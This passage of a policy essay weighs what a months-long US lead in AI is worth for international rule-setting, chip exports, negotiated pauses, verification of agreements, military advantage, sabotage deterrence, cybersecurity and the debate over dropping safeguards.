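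China would have one vote, like every other member, but it proposed the organization, hosts it and will probably supply much of what the members want from it. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 27 places a year for each of the other 37 members, if all of them go to members. The offer is modest, but a small country with few AI specialists might value it more than access to a slightly better model.

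Magliveras thinks that WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty and that UN bodies would find its work hard to ignore. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's foreign ministry makes much the same argument in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), which presents help with AI skills as a way to give developing countries a stronger voice in global governance.

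Western institutions have hardly moved faster. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. The EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to enforcing it against general-purpose models. A law proposed at the start of even a 24-month lead would probably not take effect until the lead was over.

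### Standards at ISO and the ITU

China also works through older standards organizations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which brings together national standards bodies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Their standards are generally voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Countries with few experts often adopt ISO and ITU standards with little change.

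Compute brings no extra votes in either organization. Influence comes from sending people to meetings year after year with drafts that others can accept. Chinese companies have done a lot of this. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring, fields in which they sold equipment.

Persistence in standards bodies doesn't guarantee success. In 2019, Huawei and other Chinese organizations proposed a redesigned internet protocol, New IP, to the ITU, but it was not adopted after European and American opposition. ISO's main AI committee first met in Beijing in 2018, but the American standards body runs its secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organizations should manage their AI systems. It closely resembles ISO's existing standard for information security,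 and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily claim it as a victory for its own view of AI.

The UN General Assembly has been similarly even-handed. In 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and, a few months later, a Chinese-led one on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both resolutions are non-binding and were adopted without a vote.

### Selling the American stack

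The United States can influence other countries more directly by attaching conditions to its chips. The Biden administration tried this globally in January 2025 with a rule that would have sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies could have bought advanced chips freely, while most other countries would have faced limits that they could ease by meeting American security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The American compute lead was about as large then as it is now, but the administration said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

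The US government has since put more emphasis on promoting AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centers to models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and government agencies can support them with loans and guarantees.

The largest early deals came from direct negotiations with Gulf governments. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners in its first gigawatt. That November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The approved chips would fill only a small part of the planned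 campus.

G42 is also the clearest case of a foreign company changing its behavior to get American technology. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. The following April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

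The case supports part of Anthropic's theory, because American control of scarce chips and cloud services got a foreign company to accept American conditions. But America's lead in those lasts for years, and the leverage would have been much the same whether its lead in models was four months or fourteen. The conditions dealt with security and Chinese suppliers. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy, and nothing in the chip sales required them to protect civil liberties, which Anthropic hopes American leadership will promote.

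In June 2026, a Commerce Department order, sent in a single letter, cut off access to Anthropic's models for customers in every country, including US allies, for more than two weeks. Using leverage this way gives governments that depend on American models a reason to keep an alternative, even if they have no quarrel with Washington.

### Cheap Chinese models and data centers

Chinese AI reaches foreign users with fewer conditions. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that developers from Japan to Africa were building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were also expanding their AI cloud services abroad, mainly in emerging markets. Like the download and token figures, this is evidence of wide use but gives little indication of how much money the companies make.

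China has no obvious way to turn this use into rules. A Japanese company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it even if Beijing objects, and can retrain the model if it dislikes the answers, as Perplexity did with R1. Open weights may still spread technical defaults, but Beijing has little it can withhold from the companies using them.

A data center's operator can raise prices, cut off customers or hand over their data, and Anthropic's second scenario attributes much of Beijing's influence to Chinese data centers. But China is short of chips at home, and exporting them in volume would leave its own developers with fewer. Such exports can also be politically sensitive. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI processors, then retracted the statement within about a day.

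Chinese models often run on American chips. The United States would therefore have more leverage than China to impose rules on a Malaysian or Brazilian company that runs Kimi on Nvidia hardware.

### Ding's case for diffusion

In the argument so far, a country gains influence by having a product that others need. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) describes a slower route to power through general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. These have uses across the economy, keep improving and require businesses to reorganize before they get much benefit. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains more power than the one that invents it or dominates the industry that makes it.

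In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan took a large share of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics. American businesses made wider use of computers, which is part of why Japan didn't overtake the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. In both cases Ding gives more credit to a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to particular jobs than to a few brilliant laboratories.

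The theory makes a lead of a few months look unimportant. It also implies that a country would come to set rules for others by using AI well for decades. Its economy would be richer, and other countries would follow its rules to sell to its customers, as they now do with the EU.

China would not necessarily win. ChinAI reports that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic providers, and Ding thinks China is generally weak at spreading new technology. Chan is more impressed. He says Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI first than about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government services through programs such as AI Plus. The Chinese company Unitree, for example, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but production figures are a poor guide to diffusion because they don't show whether buyers get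 useful work from the robots.

AI might also spread faster than earlier technologies. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories did not get most of their power from electric motors until around 1920, largely because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Anyone with a computer can use AI, and it can do some of the work of integrating itself into a business.

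Ding accepts that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development, but points to an OpenAI experiment in building a product with no handwritten code. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganize their jobs. Ding reasons that if adapting was hard for three people at OpenAI, it will take a whole economy much longer. One reader commented under the essay that Ding gives rapid self-improvement a single sentence and otherwise dismisses the possibility.

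The reader has a point, because the experiment used models that developers have since replaced. But better models don't remove every delay. A hospital still has to work out who is liable for a mistake, and a ministry still has to buy the system. The disagreement is largely about which uses matter. Adoption can take only weeks when one organization can apply a capability by itself. Anthropic says Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month after getting access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A short lead could matter a great deal for uses like that. Ding's history seems a better guide to influence through trade and growth, which requires changes in millions of organizations.

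### The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States once had a far larger lead in a dangerous technology. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. During those four years it tried and failed to establish international rules for atomic energy.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Bernard Baruch added penalties that no country could veto and presented the revised plan to the UN in June. Under this plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

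The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed first, and it wanted to keep its veto. From Moscow's point of view, the plan would have stopped Soviet research while the Americans kept their weapons and their knowledge of how to make more. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb, with help from spies.

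A large lead may not improve the chances of agreement with Beijing. A follower has good reason to reject rules that would keep it behind, and the bigger the lead, the more it would lose by accepting them. The main nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Ding warns that stricter chip controls could undermine cooperation with China on safety, particularly if governments want to verify an agreement using features built into the chips.

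The lead did help with countries that were not rivals. Ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American plan. In the 1950s the United States began supplying research reactors and fuel to other countries if they promised not to use them for weapons. Inspections to enforce such promises later became part of the international system. What Washington is doing with chips in the Gulf resembles these supply agreements more than it resembles anything in Baruch's proposal.

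AI differs greatly from atomic bombs. Governments were the only customers for atomic bombs, while businesses everywhere buy AI, so an AI leader can spread technical defaults through ordinary sales without a treaty. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors and give up a weapon it badly wanted, whereas many AI rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would require far less of China.

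The United States has less time to use its lead in AI than it had with the atomic bomb. Its nuclear monopoly was complete and lasted four years, while its AI models are only months ahead and its closest followers already have most of the same capabilities. However, AI may speed up its own development, whereas having atomic bombs did not make American physicists much faster at designing new ones. The nuclear case therefore offers little evidence about how a rival would respond to that kind of acceleration.

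## What lead time is worth in safety, bargaining and military power

A country six months ahead in AI could slow down to make its models safer, negotiate limits with its rival, or try to turn its better models into military power. It can't do all of these fully, because a leader that slows down for safety has less time to build weapons before its rival catches up.

### Slowing down and staying ahead

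Safety researchers need time to study each generation of models before developers build the next. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study models at any given level of capability. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at all intellectual work.) A leader that can slow down without losing its place can give researchers more time.

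The obvious limit on a pause is the length of the lead, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a leader might be able to stop for longer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn each month, so it slows down as it catches up and near the end relies only on its own research.

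Let *u* be the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts. The follower then needs ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months to catch up. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the catch-up time is longer than its original lag by a factor of

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With *u* at about 3.9, the follower gets four fifths of its progress from the leader and the factor is 2, so a leader six months ahead could halt for 12 months before the follower caught up. The follower would close more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and take another six months to close the rest. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months.

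The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then calculated what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader for both to be true. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, that share would be 58%, but nobody has measured the actual share.

The formula also leaves out growth in compute, which helps whoever is still working. In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Suppose a follower is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of progress with more compute than the leader had at the time.

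For a follower that relies on its own research, Gan gives the catch-up time as

*T* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (1 − *e*^(−*γL*)) / *κ*]

where *L* is the lag in months, *κ* is the follower's research capacity relative to the leader's, and *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058. The formula gives these limits on how long a leader could halt:

| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
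|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 months | 9.7 months |
| Half | 6.0 months | 12.5 months |
| A tenth | 11.3 months | 21 months |

A lead four times as long allows a pause only about twice as long, because the leader made its earlier progress with much less compute and the follower can repeat it quickly. The compute ratio matters about as much as the length of the lead. A leader six months ahead of a follower with a tenth of its compute can pause for longer than a leader two years ahead of a follower with equal compute. All these pauses would be shorter if the follower could also copy the leader.

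A pause by the leader greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the follower's AI also becomes less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. But both figures assume that the follower stops being a danger once the leader has AI better than human scientists in every field, perhaps because the leader intervenes. If the follower carries on to the same point, the pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%. If the follower also adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the risk after a pause is 47%. These percentages depend on an assumed level of danger and are not forecasts, but they suggest that sharing safety research with a rival could matter as much as staying ahead of it.

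Slowing down at the wrong time can raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk and so slows the leader most when its models are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up at the most dangerous stage, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

A single company can use very little of a national lead in this way, because its American rivals are close behind. To use more of it, the US government would have to make all the leading American developers slow down together, and the current administration has shown no wish to do that.

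### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

Anthropic expects Beijing to cooperate more readily with a country that is far ahead. A follower has good reason to call off a race it thinks it will lose, and a leader with time to spare can offer to stop without much risk. The Baruch Plan illustrates the opposite argument, that a follower will not accept an agreement that keeps it in second place. If two countries are nearly level, an agreement would spare both a race that neither is sure of winning, but each would have little time to react if the other cheated.

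Gan's model of an agreement includes both arguments. Each country can pause or secretly carry on, with these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country carries on | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, each country does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Inspections can change this if they catch a cheater in time for the other country to restart its own program. Suppose inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the honest country has *w* months to respond before it loses its position. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheater gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, so cheating does not pay as long as

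*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

A shorter response time therefore requires more inspection. But neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so with Gan's assumed inspection cost, the agreement works only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond.

If a follower cheats from the start of a pause, the leader has 12 months to respond before the follower catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. The time to respond falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and to 5.7 months two years in. From month 19, the inspections needed cost more than the agreement is worth, even if both countries have kept their word and the capability gap has not changed.

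The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures suggest that such a pause would need better terms than those in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement workable until about month 32. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research makes cooperation more valuable, which keeps the agreement workable until about month 25. Limiting new chips should also help, since growth in the number of chips shortens the response time.

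A longer lead helps here by giving the leader more time to respond. If the follower had the leader's compute and was still six months behind, the leader would have only 4.4 months to respond, and no agreement could start unless inspections cost about half as much. But a lead also affects what each country expects from a race. In Gan's main example, each expects an equal share of control over the outcome. If the leader expects 55% instead, the follower gains less from stopping and more from cheating, and the agreement becomes unworkable after about 11 months. At 60%, it lasts less than three months. A large lead in capability usually raises the leader's expected share too, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

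The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. In the main scenario, a cheating follower that overtakes the halted leader still finishes second once the leader restarts, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan also counts inspections only as an expense, although they can reveal secrets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this risk makes ordinary arms control a poor fit for AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into both. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI.

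Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs. They doubt that winning a race would let a country dominate the others, so they rank racing alone no higher than mutual restraint. A country with those payoffs would race only if it expected its rival to. Reassurance might then be enough to prevent a race, and an agreement would need less inspection. The difficulty of reaching an agreement therefore depends a good deal on what leaders think they could do by winning.

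### Decisive strategic advantage

At most, a lead could give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world. The usual argument is that AI able to do most work would speed up economic growth and technological progress, which would bring overwhelming military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against countries with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a further belief, that beyond some point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

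Nobody knows how long a lead one country would need to dominate another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine capability rising through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. A six-month lead would be enough only if AI passed through many levels in that time, which would probably require automated research to speed up progress enormously.

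The leader would also need time to build and deploy what its AI invented. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new class of missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Six months is long enough to deploy software or change a battle plan, and two years might be long enough to build a lot of drones, but neither is long enough to replace a fleet. The delay also hurts defenders, because a navy might take years to fix a weakness that AI found in its nuclear missile submarines.

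Nuclear weapons are probably the largest obstacle to turning an AI lead into military dominance. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a country with vastly better AI could not count on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or on stopping the missiles that survived. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and it could still lose several cities even if the plan was 95% successful.

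Some analysts are less confident, and worry that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defense work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people predicting what a far smarter AI could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to doubt any confident prediction, including predictions of victory.

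A rival could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five protects against the most determined attempts by the best-equipped states, and a company could not reach that level in a few months. And if research accelerated so quickly that a short lead became a huge one, the leader might lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

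Governments' beliefs may matter more than whether any of this is possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a country might attack because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if the fear was groundless. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI, since both have nuclear weapons and many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

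### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond before the leader can use its advantage. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a counterpart to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and later with strikes on its data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that promises of good behavior would not prevent an attack, because Russia, for example, would not trust the United States' assurances about how it would use a superintelligence.

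If MAIM works, a longer lead is less useful than it looks, because it gives rivals a stronger reason to attack. A follower would also have some bargaining power that doesn't depend on the quality of its models.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI sabotage lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to strike. Sabotage might fail, the victim might rebuild elsewhere, or the attack could start a larger war. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a six-month lead is enough for the US to dominate China.

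A reply under their essay, apparently by a co-author of the MAIM paper, suggests a red line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. It argues that such research would take months to produce results and that other states could detect and disrupt it. It adds that even a lead of a few months could be dangerous if research accelerated.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had crossed the suggested line. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, had to guess how much of the company's faster progress was due to AI. A foreign intelligence service would have less information and would be watching several companies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining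 MAIM* identifies a similar assumption behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier call for airstrikes on data centers that violate an international moratorium. Such a threat works only if outsiders can detect some stage of development and an attack at that stage would prevent the next one.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have suggested less aggressive ways to keep the peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as Cold War governments protected their missiles. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends that the United States and China combine resilience with restraint and assurances to each other. A country that expects to survive falling behind has less reason to attack the leader.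 However, resilience makes sabotage less effective, so a government cannot easily pursue both resilience and MAIM.

### Cyberattack and defense

A lead of months is most likely to matter in computer security. Software takes days to deploy, so the leader can use a new capability almost immediately.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use this time for defense, finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, when open-weight models were some months behind in cyber skills. For defenders, the useful part of such a lead is the time left after developers write a fix and users install it. A web browser can update itself in days, but a hospital or power company with old equipment may need more than six months and would benefit far more from a two-year lead.

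A government could also use the time to attack. It might break into a rival's networks while the rival's defenses were weaker and keep its access after the rival caught up. Rendall and colleagues note that a country could enter a military crisis without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems. A short lead could therefore have lasting effects, although the victim might use its own improved models to find the intruder.

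Using software flaws for attack conflicts with defending against them because countries use much of the same software. Fixing a flaw also protects rivals, while keeping it secret for use in attacks leaves a government's own citizens exposed. Followers a few months behind might soon find the flaw themselves. Pilz and colleagues caution that defense may be much harder in biology, where learning of a danger early does not necessarily produce a remedy.

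### Whether leads justify dropping safeguards

Many American politicians and companies say regulation would slow the United States down and let China win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down significantly, and arriving first adds more security than careless development removes.

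Abiri argues that a lead would not last, because Chinese models were rapidly closing the gap even though the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure. A country that drops its safeguards would therefore accept a permanent risk for a few months' advantage. The short lags measured since then support Abiri's argument, though stricter chip controls could still lengthen them.

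The case that rules do not slow developers is weaker. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. Reporting an accident to a state agency takes a developer very little time, far less than a six-month pause. Tests before public release fall in between, because they delay sales but need not delay research if the company can already use the model internally.

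The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be decisive. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as it used to, a rule that delayed the leader by a month would set it back by ten months of progress at the old pace. Abiri accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive benefit, such as a breakthrough in defense.

But safeguards matter most when progress is very fast, because developers then have the least time to notice that a model is going wrong. A leader that lost control of its AI would gain nothing by being first. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against long mandatory delays than against testing, secure data centers or incident reports. Good security would also help preserve the lead by making theft harder.

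Safeguards could also help a country that comes second. RAND argued in July 2026 that even a modest advantage in managing risk and recovering from accidents could let that country pull ahead later. This is plausible if AI causes expensive but survivable failures in infrastructure and supply chains, since a country that had prepared for them would lose less. Safeguards would not help the second country catch up if the first to build a much more powerful AI could dominate the rest.
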